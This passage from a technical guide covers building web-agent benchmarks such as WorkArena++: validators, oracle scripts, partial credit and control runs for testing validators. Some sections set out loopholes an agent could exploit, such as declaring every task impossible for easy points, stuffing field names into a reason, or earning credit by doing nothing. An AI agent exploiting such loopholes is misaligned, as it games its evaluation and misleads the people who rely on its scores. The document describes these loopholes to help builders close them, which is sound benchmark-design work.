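In one invalid success, the agent added a new patient and returned a plausible record, but the database row contained the insurance number 4212505 instead of 1234567890. Invalid successes also include wrong answers, such as a wrong patient number returned from a search. Since 11 of the 28 tasks are not meant to change any data, an invalid success doesn't necessarily mean a damaged record.

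The rule covers only what the benchmark monitors. In the report-export task, the main check is that a PDF exists, so an export with the wrong contents might pass. Still, the four categories preserve a difference that a reward of 0 or 1 hides. In the expense example, an agent that gives up with all five lines intact and an agent that empties the list both get 0. A natural place to record which happened would be the fourth value returned by WorkArena's `validate()`, which holds additional information about the verdict.

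### Joining the validators of a workflow

Boisvert and colleagues combine the validators of a workflow's simpler tasks in one of two ways. Sequential validation checks the steps one by one, as in the onboarding task, while global validation queries the database for the result of the whole workflow. The builder can extend the onboarding workflow by adding a task, such as giving the new employee a first assignment, with its own oracle and validator.

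Sequential validation reuses existing code and can confirm a step whose evidence later disappears, such as a filter on a list. But it can miss a later action that undoes an earlier step. If the agent created a user, passed that check, and later deleted the account by mistake, a sequential validator that never rechecked the first step would not catch the error. A global check would catch the missing account but miss the filter. A safe compromise is to check temporary evidence when it appears and all lasting records again at the end.

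The builder also has to connect the validators. One might confirm that a user called Maria Lopez exists, and another that a laptop belongs to someone called Maria Lopez. If the database already contained a different Maria Lopez who had a laptop, both could pass even though the new employee had none. The first validator should send the new user's identifier to the next.

To pass at level L3, the agent must also set its ticket to "Closed - Complete" and save the form with the "Update" button. In the human study, several participants changed the setting but didn't save it, so the validator marked their work as incomplete. The organisers then made a general announcement about the button, and the error did not recur. Participants therefore had some help with the pass condition in reaching the reported human success rate of 93.9%.

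A validator should check the work itself, not just the ticket's status. In one failed L3 run, the agent mistook the details in the ticket for work already done and tried to close the ticket. A validator that checked only the status could have passed that run.

### Scoring impossible tasks

An agent declares a WorkArena++ task impossible by calling `report_infeasible(reason)`, an action that Boisvert and colleagues added to BrowserGym. In one version of the impossible tasks, the declaration is enough to pass. In the other, the reason must also identify the obstacle, for example by naming the form field that doesn't exist.

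When a validator requires only that the agent declare a task impossible, the agent can pass by giving up. The standard evaluation set has 235 instances at L2, of which 32 are impossible, and 16 of those require no reason. If the validator accepts the declaration alone for those 16, an agent that immediately declared every task impossible would score 6.8%. GPT-4o scored 3.0% on the same set in 2024. A builder can expose this strategy by reporting results on impossible tasks separately, along with the share of feasible tasks that the agent declared impossible.

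If the task requires a reason and the validator only searches it for the missing field's name, an agent could pass by listing every field in the instruction. The builder also has to decide what the agent may do before declaring the task impossible. The agent might fill in the fields that exist, submit the form, and then report the missing one. If the user would not want that partial record, the condition should also require an unchanged database.

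### Errors reported during a run

BrowserGym can call the validator after every action, so a reward of 0 may mean only that the agent has not finished yet. The validator also returns a "done" flag that shows whether the run is over. In the Eiffel Tower tutorial, it returns a reward of 0 and a flag of false until the agent reaches the article, then a reward of 1 and a flag of true. A validator can also end a run as a failure by returning a reward of 0 and a flag of true.

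This allows the validator to treat minor and critical errors differently. If the agent has left a mandatory field empty, the validator can return a message and let the run continue. Drouin and colleagues count sending invalid data to the database as a critical error. Similarly, when an agent asked to order an iPad mini ordered an iPad mini case, the run ended because WorkArena treats an order as the end of the task. In the expense example, the agent can still delete a remaining duplicate, but the loss of C is permanent.

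Ending a run at the first mistake is stricter than judging the final state. *EgoUseBench* does not penalise mistakes that the agent corrects before it stops. This rule works better for a shopping basket, where the agent can remove a wrong item, than for an order that has already gone to a supplier.

Ending a run at the first success risks passing an agent that would have gone on to fail. Suppose an agent wrongly decides to delete all five expense lines, one at a time and in random order. There is a 40% chance that its first two deletions are one A and one B, which leaves the list briefly correct. A validator that runs after every action would stop there and return 1. Waiting until the agent says it has finished avoids these false passes. At L3, requiring the agent to close the ticket has much the same effect.

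Messages also change what the score measures. An agent that learns which field is wrong can try to correct it, while one that receives no message has to find the error itself. Even a bare verdict helps, as in the WorkArena++ human study, where participants had a "Validate" button and an automatic check that showed whether the task was solved, so they could keep working until it was. A builder who shows messages to some agents and not to others cannot fairly compare their scores.

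### All-or-nothing reward and partial credit

WorkArena gives no partial credit. That suits short tasks, but *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, argues that pass/fail scoring is too coarse for them. An agent that completes most of the work but misses a final step gets the same score as one that makes no progress. OSWorld 2.0 therefore checks the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task and gives credit for each one met.

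All-or-nothing scoring is also sensitive to faulty checks. If each of $n$ checks wrongly fails correct work with probability $e$, and these errors are independent, a fully correct run passes with probability $(1-e)^n$. *ClawMark* (2026), a benchmark of office work over several days, has between 6 and 29 checks per task. With an error rate of 1% per check, a correct run would pass 94% of the time with 6 checks and 75% of the time with 29. Under partial credit, the same errors would lower its score by an average of 1%.

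Partial credit can reward an agent that does nothing or one that deletes a record it should have kept. In the expense example, suppose the validator awards a quarter of the reward for each of four conditions: one A remains, one B remains, C remains, and unrelated records are unchanged. An agent that does nothing gets 50%, because the last two conditions were true from the start. An agent that removes both duplicates but also deletes C gets 75%.

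A better design gives credit only for progress and requires preservation. The agent earns half the reward for reducing the A lines to one and half for doing the same with the B lines, but gets 0 if any description disappears or any other record changes. Doing nothing then earns 0, removing one duplicate earns half, and deleting C earns 0 whatever else the agent did.

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, similarly sets the reward to zero if the agent fails a mandatory requirement. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), which tests personal assistants, is less strict. It gives safety checks the largest weights so that many routine successes cannot hide an unsafe action, but an agent that acts unsafely can still keep some credit. *WebArena-Pro* arranges its checks in a graph, and if a prerequisite fails, every check that depends on it fails too. Making "C remains" depend on the removal of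 the duplicates would stop an idle agent from earning credit for that check.

Partial scores also depend on how the builder divides the task. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), whose tasks require agents to gather and organise information, groups evaluation steps into checkpoints and reports several measures. Suppose a task has two checkpoints of four steps each, and an agent gets all four steps right in the first and three in the second. Its success rate is 0, its share of completed checkpoints is 50%, and its average fraction per checkpoint is 87.5%. A partial score is therefore hard to interpret unless the benchmark states its formula.

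ClawMark reports both a weighted score and strict success, which is best for long workflows. Strict success is the better headline figure because a user who asked for a clean expense list needs the whole job done. The weighted score helps distinguish between agents that rarely finish, and can reveal a check that fails suspiciously often in runs that pass all the others.

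## Writing the scripted solution

In BrowserGym, a builder writes the oracle as a Python function, `cheat(page, chat_messages)`, which receives the same live page and chat as the validator.

### A three-line oracle

The custom-task tutorial from BrowserGym contains a complete oracle for the Eiffel Tower task, which starts on Google's home page (comments added):

```python
# Type the query into the search box
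page.get_by_text("Search").fill("Eiffel Tower")
# Run the search
page.get_by_text("Google Search").click()
# Open the article
page.get_by_text("Eiffel Tower - Wikipedia").click()
```

Each line combines a locator, which tells Playwright how to find an element, with an action.

Unlike the scripted solution, an agent refers to elements by identifiers it reads from its latest observation. An example in BrowserGym's *Action space* starts a WorkArena filter task with `click('a46')`, `click('a2157')` and `fill('a2164', 'Asset tag')`. These identifiers would be a poor basis for an oracle, because an extra button or row could change the numbering. A locator that uses a label would still work after such a change, as long as the label stayed the same.

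The tutorial's locators are rather loose, though. By default, `get_by_text("Search")` matches any element whose text contains that word, which could include the "Google Search" button. Playwright raises an error if an action's locator matches more than one element. A locator that also specifies the kind of element, such as a text box named "Search", is safer.

### Frames, auto-complete fields and waiting

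ServiceNow's pages need more care. An oracle for creating an incident might look like this, with invented names for the frame, the fields and the confirmation message:

```python
def cheat(self, page, chat_messages):
    form = page.frame_locator("iframe[name='main']")
    form.get_by_label("Short description").fill(self.summary)
    form.get_by_label("Caller").press_sequentially(self.caller)
    form.get_by_role("option", name=self.caller, exact=True).click()
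    form.get_by_role("button", name="Submit").click()
    form.get_by_text("Record created").wait_for()
```

The first line of the function handles frames. An iframe is a page embedded in another page. A locator on the outer page does not search inside it, so the script has to select the right frame before it looks for a field. Playwright's *Frame* reference describes a page as a tree, with a main frame and child frames. If one iframe contains another, the script selects the outer one and then the inner one.

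The "Caller" field shows matching names as the user types. Hyperping's *Filling Forms and Typing in Playwright* explains that `fill()` replaces the field's value and triggers a single input event. `press_sequentially()` presses one key at a time, so a suggestion menu that responds to keystrokes may not open after `fill()`. Once the menu opens, the script has to click the right suggestion, and `exact=True` prevents "Ann Lee" from also matching "Ann Leeson".

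Playwright waits for an element to be visible, enabled and still before clicking it. Some lower-level calls skip these checks, and the copy of Playwright's documentation in biorate's *Interface Frame* warns that one of them can lead to flaky tests, which sometimes fail for no good reason. Playwright's checks don't cover the application's own logic. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, setting an incident's status to "Resolved" makes the "Resolution notes" field mandatory. If a field appears only after another has a certain value, the oracle has to set that value first, then wait for the field to appear.

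The last line waits for the confirmation message, which shows that the server has responded. Without this wait, the validator might query the database too early and fail a correct oracle. ServiceNow's WorkArena++ demonstration script instead pauses for one second before and after each subtask. A fixed pause is easy to write, but it wastes time on a fast server and may be too short on a slow one.

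### Sending the answer

If the task is a question, the oracle adds its answer to `chat_messages`. ServiceNow's script for the original WorkArena tasks gives the oracle an empty list as `chat_messages`. The script posts "I'm done!" in the visible chat but does not add it to the list, so the validator receives only the oracle's own messages.

BrowserGym's reference describes `chat_messages` as a list of strings, but ServiceNow's script requires each message to have a "role" and a "message" field. An oracle that added a plain string would crash the script.

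### Acting through the interface or writing to the database

The builder could skip the form and create the incident with a single `POST` request to ServiceNow's REST interface. This is faster to write and run, and a new page layout would not break it. If the request stores the same values as the form, a validator that reads only the record will return 1 for both.

An oracle that writes to the database is weaker evidence that an agent can do the task than one that uses the browser. It shows only that a passing end state exists and that the validator recognises it. The form might lack a field that the database table has, or refuse a value that the database accepts. The script might also use an administrator's credentials, while the agent's account has no permission to create incidents. An oracle that uses the browser, logged in to the agent's account, would run into all of these problems.

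WorkArena's oracles work through the browser, which is the better choice for a benchmark of web agents, but they still have advantages over an agent. In their 2024 experiments, Drouin and colleagues cut the end off long page descriptions to fit the model's limit, which was 40,000 tokens for GPT-4o. An oracle can click a button at the bottom of a page even when that part of the description has been cut, so it can complete a feasible task that the agent can't complete in that set-up.

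A database script is still useful as a second tool because it can produce a correct end state in moments. The builder can use the script to test the validator on thousands of task instances, and can run the slower browser oracle on just a sample.

### Finding the answer instead of starting with it

An oracle can use the interface throughout and still have an unfair advantage if it starts with information the agent cannot get. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) advises that the solution should solve the problem as an agent would, using examples from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In a diagnostic task, for instance, the oracle should run commands to find the fault before it fixes anything. One of Bercovich's warning signs is an encryption task whose solution already contains the key. That script would pass even if the key were nowhere in the environment.

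The same mistake is easy to make in a browser benchmark. In the WorkArena++ expense task, `setup()` creates the expense lines, so an oracle could get the duplicates' identifiers from it and delete those lines. It would succeed even if the agent couldn't see the dates that determine which line to keep. In that case, an oracle that reads the lines from the page, groups them by description and compares their dates would fail, and the builder would discover the problem.

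WorkArena's knowledge questions lend themselves to an oracle that discovers the answer. Drouin and colleagues made sure that every article states its fact in a fixed form, "the {fact} is {item}". A script can therefore open the article and extract the answer:

```python
text = article.inner_text()
found = re.search(r"password to conference room A-561 is (\w+)", text, re.I)
chat_messages.append({"role": "assistant", "message": found.group(1)})
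```

If `setup()` had failed to load the article, this script would stop with an error, whereas a script that sent a stored copy of the password would pass.

A scripted solution cannot show that a question is clear. Drouin and colleagues checked clarity separately by giving GPT-3.5 each article with its questions, then asking GPT-4 to improve any question that GPT-3.5 answered wrongly. They used GPT-3.5 for the check because they were concerned that GPT-4, which had written the questions, might interpret its own ambiguous wording correctly.

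Some steps are hard to script faithfully. At level L3, the agent has to read a procedure written in ordinary English and apply it, which a short Playwright script can't do. A reasonable compromise is for the oracle to open the ticket, follow the link to the article, check that the article contains the expected rules, and then apply the rules as the builder coded them. This proves that the article is there and that the agent's account can open it, but not that a reader would interpret it as the builder did.

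Bercovich's more general test is whether the author can give a complete path from the instructions to the accepted answer, with each step in as much detail as the field requires. Authors sometimes fail this test because they built the task with an AI model and then removed information to make it harder, without evidence that anyone could reconstruct it. When author and reviewer disagree about a missing detail, Bercovich suggests adding it to the instructions. If the task then goes from very hard to very easy, it was testing whether the agent knew that one fact.

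### Chaining oracles into workflows

WorkArena++ mostly reuses the original WorkArena tasks as building blocks, and Boisvert and colleagues added some new ones, such as editing an existing record. The onboarding workflow has five blocks: open the page for new users, create the account, open the service catalogue, order a laptop, and fill in the form that assigns it. To select a block's oracle, ServiceNow's demonstration script passes the block's number to `cheat()` as `subtask_idx`. In simplified form, the workflow's own function needs only one line:

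```python
def cheat(self, page, chat_messages, subtask_idx):
    self.subtasks[subtask_idx].cheat(page, chat_messages)
```

Most of the difficulty is in connecting the blocks. The laptop oracle has to start in the catalogue, but the account oracle finishes somewhere else, so the builder has to put a navigation block between them. The blocks also have to use the same values. For onboarding, the builder can generate the employee's name once and give it to every block that needs it. In the restocking workflow, the agent reads a dashboard to find which items are running low and then orders more of them. The first oracle should pass the items it read to the ordering oracle. If the ordering oracle already had the list, running the solution would not reveal that the dashboard displayed the wrong items.

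Chaining also makes unreliable oracles more of a problem, because failure rates low enough to ignore in a single form can add up over a long workflow. If each of five oracles works 99% of the time and their failures are independent, the whole chain works about 95% of the time.

### From oracle length to a step limit

Drouin and colleagues counted the Playwright actions in each oracle, averaged over ten random instances per task.

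| Task type | Average oracle actions |
|---|---|
| Dashboard questions | 1–2 |
| Menu navigation | 3 |
| Knowledge questions | 4 |
| Catalogue orders | 4–9 |
| Impersonation | 7 |
| List sorts | 7.4–8.3 |
| List filters | 12.7–19.9 |
| Forms | 10–47.1 |

The average is above 15 for nine of the 33 templates: five of the six list filters and four of the five forms. With the original limit of 15 steps and one action per step, an agent that copied the oracle exactly would usually run out of steps on these tasks. The limit may partly explain why no model completed a list filter in 2024. The tasks may still have been possible within 15 steps, since the oracles, as Drouin and colleagues note, are correct but not necessarily as short as possible.

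Boisvert and colleagues set WorkArena++'s 50-step limit for budget reasons and checked it against the lengths of the oracle solutions for all 470 L2 and L3 instances in the standard evaluation set.

By a rough estimate, the action limit can be tight for onboarding. At the original tasks' average lengths, two menu navigations, creating a user and ordering a standard laptop take $3 + 17.9 + 3 + 8 = 31.9$ actions. That leaves about 18 for the form that assigns the laptop. If that form took as many actions as WorkArena's hardware-asset form, which averages 47.1, the total would be 79.

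The counts also leave out most of the work of searching. The knowledge oracle took four actions on every sampled instance, while an agent may have to open several articles to find the right one. The dashboard oracles need one or two actions, too few for much searching. An agent may also scroll, open the wrong tab or correct a mistake. The builder should therefore set the limit well above the oracle's length, and can report how many instances have an oracle longer than the limit. An agent no more efficient than the script cannot complete those instances, which caps its score.

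### Generating the task and its solution from one plan

A builder can generate the oracle with the rest of the task instead of writing it by hand. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) does this to prevent what it calls artifact drift, where the instruction, starting data, oracle and validator describe slightly different versions of the same task. Rana and Ivanov used their method, also called Anchor, to make ERP-Bench, which has 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo, an open-source enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. Companies use ERP systems to record orders, stock, production and invoices.

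A domain expert describes a type of workflow, and an engineer turns the description into a constraint program. The program defines decisions, such as how much to buy from each supplier; rules, such as delivery deadlines; and usually a quantity to minimise, such as spending. Software then picks random values for the orders, prices and stock levels, and a solver called CP-SAT looks for a provably optimal plan. If it finds one, four generators use the same solved program to produce the instruction, the starting data, the oracle and the validator.

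In one of Rana and Ivanov's examples, two customers each order 10 units of a product and the warehouse has 5, so the company has to buy 15 from two suppliers that offer equal terms. The oracle contains one optimal plan, but the validator accepts any plan that obeys the rules and costs no more than the optimum, so the agent can choose either supplier. If the builder changes the stock from 5 units to 8, the solver finds that the company needs to buy only 12, and all four parts change together. In a hand-built task, someone could update the warehouse data and forget to update the validator.

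Making the 300 tasks took about 11 minutes of computing, nearly all of it solver time. Anchor rejected another 732 samples, so only 29% of the samples became tasks. Quick preliminary checks removed 275 of the rejected samples, and the solver ran out of time on the other 457. Rana and Ivanov describe the rejected samples as infeasible, which is too strong for the 457 because a timeout doesn't prove that a problem has no solution. The filter may therefore favour problems that CP-SAT solves quickly, though these aren't necessarily easy for agents.

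Every oracle received full reward from its validator, and an agent that did nothing received zero on every task. This shows that the generated parts are consistent, but they could share a mistake. If the expert forgets a rule, the instruction, oracle and validator will all omit it and the oracle will still pass, a limitation Rana and Ivanov acknowledge. When two people write the oracle and validator separately, a mismatch can reveal that one of them has misread the task. Anchor prevents most such mismatches, so it also removes this warning. An independent expert should therefore review the plan itself. Rana and Ivanov arranged this by having practitioners review early tasks.

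Anchor's oracle also writes its solution directly into Odoo, so it can't show that a task is feasible in a browser. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44.3% of the tasks (about 133) through the browser in at least one of five attempts, and 60.7% when it wrote code against Odoo's programming interface. If the validator judged the browser runs correctly, those 133 or so tasks are feasible in a browser, and the others may be too.

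Across all completed configurations, agents obeyed every rule in 25.9% of attempts and found an optimal plan in 17.4%. Stronger models have appeared since. In 16,159 attempts, no agent beat the solver's optimum while obeying every rule. Such a result would have exposed an error in the constraint program or a gap in the validator, so a certified optimum provides a useful check that ordinary oracles lack.

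### Replaying a generated solution in a browser

*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) generates whole websites along with the tasks, and tests the solutions through the interface. It uses four AI agents. The first plans a task, and the second builds a static website with an expected answer and a written solution path. The third repairs faults and adds irritations found on real websites, such as cookie prompts, pop-up advertisements and slow responses. The fourth follows the solution path in a Chromium browser, the same kind the evaluated agents will use.

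This last agent first checks that the reasoning in the path leads to the expected answer. It then carries out the path one action at a time, looking at a screenshot and the page's structure before each one. The task passes if the agent reaches the expected answer within 50 actions. If the same action fails three times in a row, the agent marks the task as unsolvable. Failed tasks go back for repair or are discarded.

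WebForge generated 1,260 tasks and kept 934, or 74.1%. The filter appears to have removed only slightly more tasks from the hardest level than from the easiest, although the replaying agent could be expected to fail more often on hard tasks. The published scores are consistent with 301, 340 and 293 surviving tasks at the three levels, from easiest to hardest, out of 420 generated at each. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the evaluated models, solved 75.9% of the surviving tasks, with 86.4% at the easiest level and 58.0% at the hardest.

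A replay by a model is less exact than a run of a fixed script. The agent can close an unexpected pop-up that would stop a script, which is useful on a deliberately messy website. But it might also work around an error in the written path, or fail a good task through its own mistake, so some of the 326 lost tasks may have been solvable. The builder can turn the actions from a successful replay into an ordinary script, which would then give the same solution every time.

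WebForge's step limit can also leave agents little room to explore the site. The benchmark accepts solutions of up to 50 actions and gives the evaluated agents the same limit, so a task whose known solution takes 49 actions would leave an agent only one to spare.

### The cost compared with hand-coding

Published figures for human effort differ enormously, but they don't measure the same work.

| Approach | Reported human effort | Result | Effort per task |
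|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, by hand | About 3,000 hours | 175 tasks | 17 hours |
| Terminal Bench, slowest tasks | Well over 40 hours each | – | Over 40 hours |
| Anchor | 40 hours of expert time | 300 tasks | 8 minutes |
| WebForge | No manual annotation | 934 tasks | – |

Rana and Ivanov's figure for TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated company, covers building the tasks as well as the solutions. Bercovich's 40 hours are the combined work of an author and a reviewer. Anchor's 40 hours cover interviews with ERP practitioners and their reviews of the tasks, but apparently not the engineers' work on the constraint programs and generators. WebForge's figure leaves out the work of developing the system and the cost of running its models.

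Hand-coding also looks better when one oracle serves many instances. WorkArena has about 600 instances per template, while Anchor made 300 tasks from 29 workflow patterns. Once the template exists, either approach can produce another instance with almost no extra work. Anchor mainly saves work in keeping complicated instances consistent, particularly when the right answer is an optimum that a person could not easily calculate.

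Neither generator would replace WorkArena's oracles. WebForge creates its own websites, so it can't supply solutions for an existing product such as ServiceNow. Anchor suits tasks whose results are saved in the company's records, but filtering an open list saves nothing there. Someone still has to write the Playwright script for tasks like these.

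## Testing the pair before release

Once both programs exist, the first test is to run the oracle and check whether the validator returns 1. Every task needs this test, but a pass is weaker evidence than it may seem.

### What a passing oracle run proves

If the oracle script completes a task instance and the validator passes it, we know that the script can complete that instance, at least with the account, speed and number of steps it used. We also know that the validator accepts at least one outcome.

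The run does not show that the validator accepts other correct outcomes or rejects wrong ones. In the expense example, the oracle passes under all six conditions the builder might have written, including the five faulty ones, and it would also pass under a validator that always returns 1.

The run doesn't test whether the instruction is clear, because the oracle script never reads it and would still score 1 if the builder deleted the instruction. A pass also doesn't confirm that the oracle did what the instruction requires, because the validator checks the outcome against its author's understanding of the task, and the same person often writes both programs.

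Suppose the instruction is to close all incidents opened before 1 June, but the author codes this as "on or before 1 June" in both the oracle and the validator. The two will agree on every instance. If the data include an incident opened on 1 June, an agent that follows the instruction gets 0, and one that makes the author's mistake gets 1. Having different people write the two programs would help, although an ambiguous instruction could mislead both people.

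### Saved solutions on altered tasks

Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, tested how much a saved solution reveals about an altered task. They built 16 small tasks in payments, report delivery, calendar booking and access control, each with a main route to the goal and an approved backup route. They then made five altered versions of each task and replayed a saved solution that uses the main route on these and the original. The tasks were small enough for an exhaustive search to establish whether any approved route still reached the goal, and no AI agent took part.

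A version counted as valid if it was still the same task, could still be completed, and contained only permitted changes.

| Version | Cases | Saved solution works | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Harmless note added | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Main route disabled | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Main route renamed | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Both routes disabled | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Extra recipient accepted | 16 | 16 | 0 |

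The saved solution worked on only 32 of the 64 valid versions. On the other 32, its route was missing or renamed, but the backup route still led to the goal. The saved solution also worked on 16 versions whose success condition had changed to accept an additional recipient. Its steps still reached the original recipient, so replaying them did not reveal the change.

Of the 48 versions that passed the replay, 32 were valid, and half of all valid versions failed it. These shares depend on the mix of versions Shahriyar and colleagues chose, so they don't estimate how often replays mislead in practice. But replays can mislead in the same ways on any benchmark. If a WorkArena oracle fails after someone renames a menu, the task may be fine and only the script may need repair. If someone changes the validator to accept more outcomes, the old oracle will still pass.

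The same study shows how an omission shared by both programs escapes notice. Shahriyar and colleagues judged a larger set of 192 versions under three definitions of the task. Eighty versions passed under a definition that allowed either route, and 128 passed under one that also ignored the recipient. The 48 additional versions all had a changed or added recipient. The researchers had deliberately left the recipient out of this definition's protected facts, required outcome and feasibility test, so no remaining check could catch the change. A builder who forgets a requirement while writing both programs creates the same gap.

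### The WorkArena++ human trial

People have to read the instruction to attempt a task, so their success provides a kind of evidence that the oracle can't. In the WorkArena++ trial, 15 volunteers worked on 49 instances at level L2 and their 49 counterparts at L3. They failed three at each level, for an overall success rate of 93.9%. The trial therefore covered at most 49 of the 341 workflows and provides no direct evidence about the rest.

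The participants were not typical users, as Boisvert and colleagues report that 11 of the 15 had worked at ServiceNow. That figure overstates their experience with the product, since four of the 11 were student researchers who did not use it in their work, and seven of the 15 said they were first-time users. Participants also had no limit on the number of actions, while the agents had 50 steps, so a task that a person can finish may still be too long for an agent.

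The trial is weaker evidence about the validators, because participants could see the verdict as they worked. If the validator rejected a participant's first correct attempt, the participant could try another way, and the records would show a success. If it passed unfinished work, the participant had no reason to continue. A builder who wants to test the validator as well should hide the verdict until the participant declares the task finished, and investigate every case where the participant and the validator disagree.

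### Control runs, in order

The next step is to give the validator runs whose right verdict the builder already knows.

| Step | Control run | Right result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The oracle, on every seed used for scoring | 1 | Broken instance, or a validator that rejects the intended solution |
| 2 | A run that does nothing | 0 | A condition that is true from the start |
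| 3 | Near misses, each with one thing wrong | 0 | A missing or ineffective check |
| 4 | The right answer without the required changes | 0 | A validator that reads only the chat |
| 5 | Other outcomes that the instruction allows | 1 | A validator that insists on the oracle's outcome |
| 6 | The same finished run, scored twice | Same verdict and same state | A validator that changes what it reads |
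| 7 | Several runs, scored in another order | Same verdicts | Data that leaks from one verdict into the next |

#### The oracle on every seed

*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) does this systematically. Its 33 tasks involve calls to web services and don't use a browser. The agent has to reuse items such as download links and login tokens before they expire, without altering a character. Wang and colleagues admitted a task only if its oracle passed on all ten seeds, which required 330 runs.

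They conclude that every task is "provably solvable". Ten clean runs support this for the instances tested, but they are weak evidence about the others a template could generate. If 5% of a template's instances are faulty, ten randomly chosen seeds will all pass about 60% of the time, because $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. A builder would need 59 seeds for a 95% chance of hitting at least one faulty instance. Testing exactly the seeds used for the published scores is more practical. WorkArena++ reserves seeds 0 to 9 for evaluation, so its maintainers could run every oracle on all the instances those seeds generate.

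The oracle passes the ContractBench task `multi-turn-recall`, but every model evaluated scores 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents may need a different architecture for tasks like this. But the instruction might also be unclear, or the agents' set-up might make the task impossible, and the oracle runs can't rule out either. ContractBench has no human baseline, so a few human attempts at this task would be an easy way to find out more.

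The seeds also have to change data that affects the validator's verdict. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 checking programs that two language models wrote for tasks on business web services, such as the project tracker Linear. On the starting data each program had been written for, 172 judged every outcome correctly. Changing the record or value that the task depended on caused errors in nine of those 172. Changing unrelated data did not alter any verdicts.

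One of these tasks required an item's status to stay unchanged. The status was "Active" when the model wrote the program, so the program hard-coded that word. On new data where the item started as "Dormant", the program rejected runs that correctly left the status alone and accepted one that changed it to "Active". A human author could easily make the same mistake, and testing on more seeds would not reveal it if the item started as "Active" in all of them.

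Ning and colleagues also replayed a solution from the old data on new data that required a different result. Such a replay is a good negative control because it was correct on the old data. Eleven of the 192 programs wrongly accepted the replay. One had judged all 12 outcomes in its main test correctly, but accepted a replay that left out a newly required file.

#### Doing nothing

To test a run that does nothing, the builder calls `setup()` and then `validate()`. The check is so quick that there is no reason to skip any seeds, and Rana and Ivanov ran it on every task they generated.

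An agent that does nothing may pass some instances of a template and fail others. A sorting task, for example, might randomly require the order the list is already in. Only some seeds would produce such an instance, so a test on one seed could easily miss the problem. Impossible tasks also need this test, because to pass them an agent should have to declare them impossible.

#### Near misses

*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes four states for testing a validator: an incomplete start, a correct result, a near miss and a valid alternative. Its example is a sales report with 420 for the North region and 380 for the South, 800 in total. The validator should reject a missing report and a near miss that omits the regional detail. It should accept a complete table and an equivalent chart. The near miss breaks only one requirement, so if it passes, the builder knows which check is at fault.

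The easiest way to make a near miss is to spoil a correct run. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did this on four existing benchmarks of coding, command-line and customer-service tasks to decide which verdicts to trust. Depending on the benchmark, it cut the oracle script short, removed an agent's last change to the database, or corrupted one of the oracle's output files. In WorkArena++, the builder could skip the `cheat()` call for one subtask, or let the oracle finish and then change one field of the record through the REST interface.

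A person should confirm the right verdict for each spoiled run, because an oracle's last action may be unnecessary, and removing it would then leave a run that is still correct. Zhang and colleagues reviewed by hand every run whose verdict contradicted the intended one.

The control runs were also tested. Deleting any one check from the validator should change the verdict on at least one control run. If it doesn't, the runs don't test that check. A form with 26 required fields therefore needs at least 26 near misses, each with a different field wrong. A short loop can generate them from the oracle's finished record.

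Testing a validator requires correct runs as well as near misses. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written validators, includes one that rejected all eight wrong cases in its test, so it would look perfect on near misses alone. It also rejected all nine correct cases.

Control runs can still leave much of a validator untested. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) evaluates a different kind of checker, which compares the behaviour of agents' tools with their documentation. In a small test domain, injected faults changed a tool's behaviour in 229 cases, and the checker missed 225 of them. It had no relevant rule for 119 of these. For another 86, it had the right rule, but none of its test inputs triggered the fault. The remaining 20 crashed the checker. Similarly, a validator's author can write the right check but never try a run that would show whether it works.

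#### An answer without the work

Some tasks require both a change and an answer, such as ordering a replacement laptop and reporting its price. The control run sends the correct price but orders nothing. The builder should also try a run that places the order without sending a message. Both runs are quick to write because the oracle already contains both steps.

#### Other correct outcomes

The builder should test different end states that the instruction permits, as well as different ways of writing the same answer. In AgentProofBench, 42 of the 48 tasks in the main experiment had two valid outcomes for each set of starting data, and the other six had one. If the builder can't think of an alternative, the builder could ask someone who hasn't seen the validator, because the validator's author will tend to think of the alternatives it already handles.

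### The audit of τ-bench's validator

Scoring a run twice, or in a different order, is worthwhile even when the validator is an ordinary program with no randomness. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, an October 2026 audit by Junjie Chen, shows why. It examines τ-bench, which has no browser. The agent plays a customer-service worker, talks to a customer played by a language model, and calls functions that read or change the database of a shop or an airline.

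τ-bench's validator resets the database and executes a stored reference solution to produce the expected final state, then compares that with the state the agent left. It also checks that the agent's messages contain certain text.

Chen wrote eight checks for a validator of this kind. Five concern its effect on the state (INV), and three use runs with a known right verdict (CTL):

- INV-1: A call to the validator does not change the state it is judging.
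- INV-2: Two calls on the same run return the same verdict and leave the same state.
- INV-3: The verdicts do not depend on the order of scoring.
- INV-4: If the validator crashes partway through, it restores the state and reports the error.
- INV-5: After the session ends, the environment still holds the state the agent left, and the record contains no extra actions.
- CTL-1: A run that achieves nothing fails, and so does one that gives the required answers without making the required changes.
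- CTL-2: The reference solution passes.
- CTL-3: An accepted alternative spelling of an answer passes.

To test these checks, Chen put seven kinds of defect into the validator, one at a time. For each kind, the last column lists any check that was the only one to catch some of the defects.

| Injected defect | Checks that raised an alarm | Indispensable check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the state and never restores it | INV-1, INV-2, INV-4, INV-5, CTL-1, CTL-2 | CTL-1 |
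| Restores the state only if nothing goes wrong | INV-1, INV-2, INV-4, INV-5, CTL-2, CTL-3 | INV-4 |
| Restores the state but not the list of actions | INV-1, INV-2, INV-4, INV-5 | None |
| Gives verdicts that depend on the scoring order | INV-3 | INV-3 |
| Always passes | CTL-1 | CTL-1 |
| Ignores the database | CTL-1 | CTL-1 |
| Requires the exact spelling of an answer | CTL-3 | CTL-3 |

CTL-2, the equivalent of an oracle run, flagged only two of the seven kinds of defect, and other checks caught everything it caught. CTL-1, which covers runs that do nothing and runs that answer without doing the work, was the only check to detect the defect in 15 cases.

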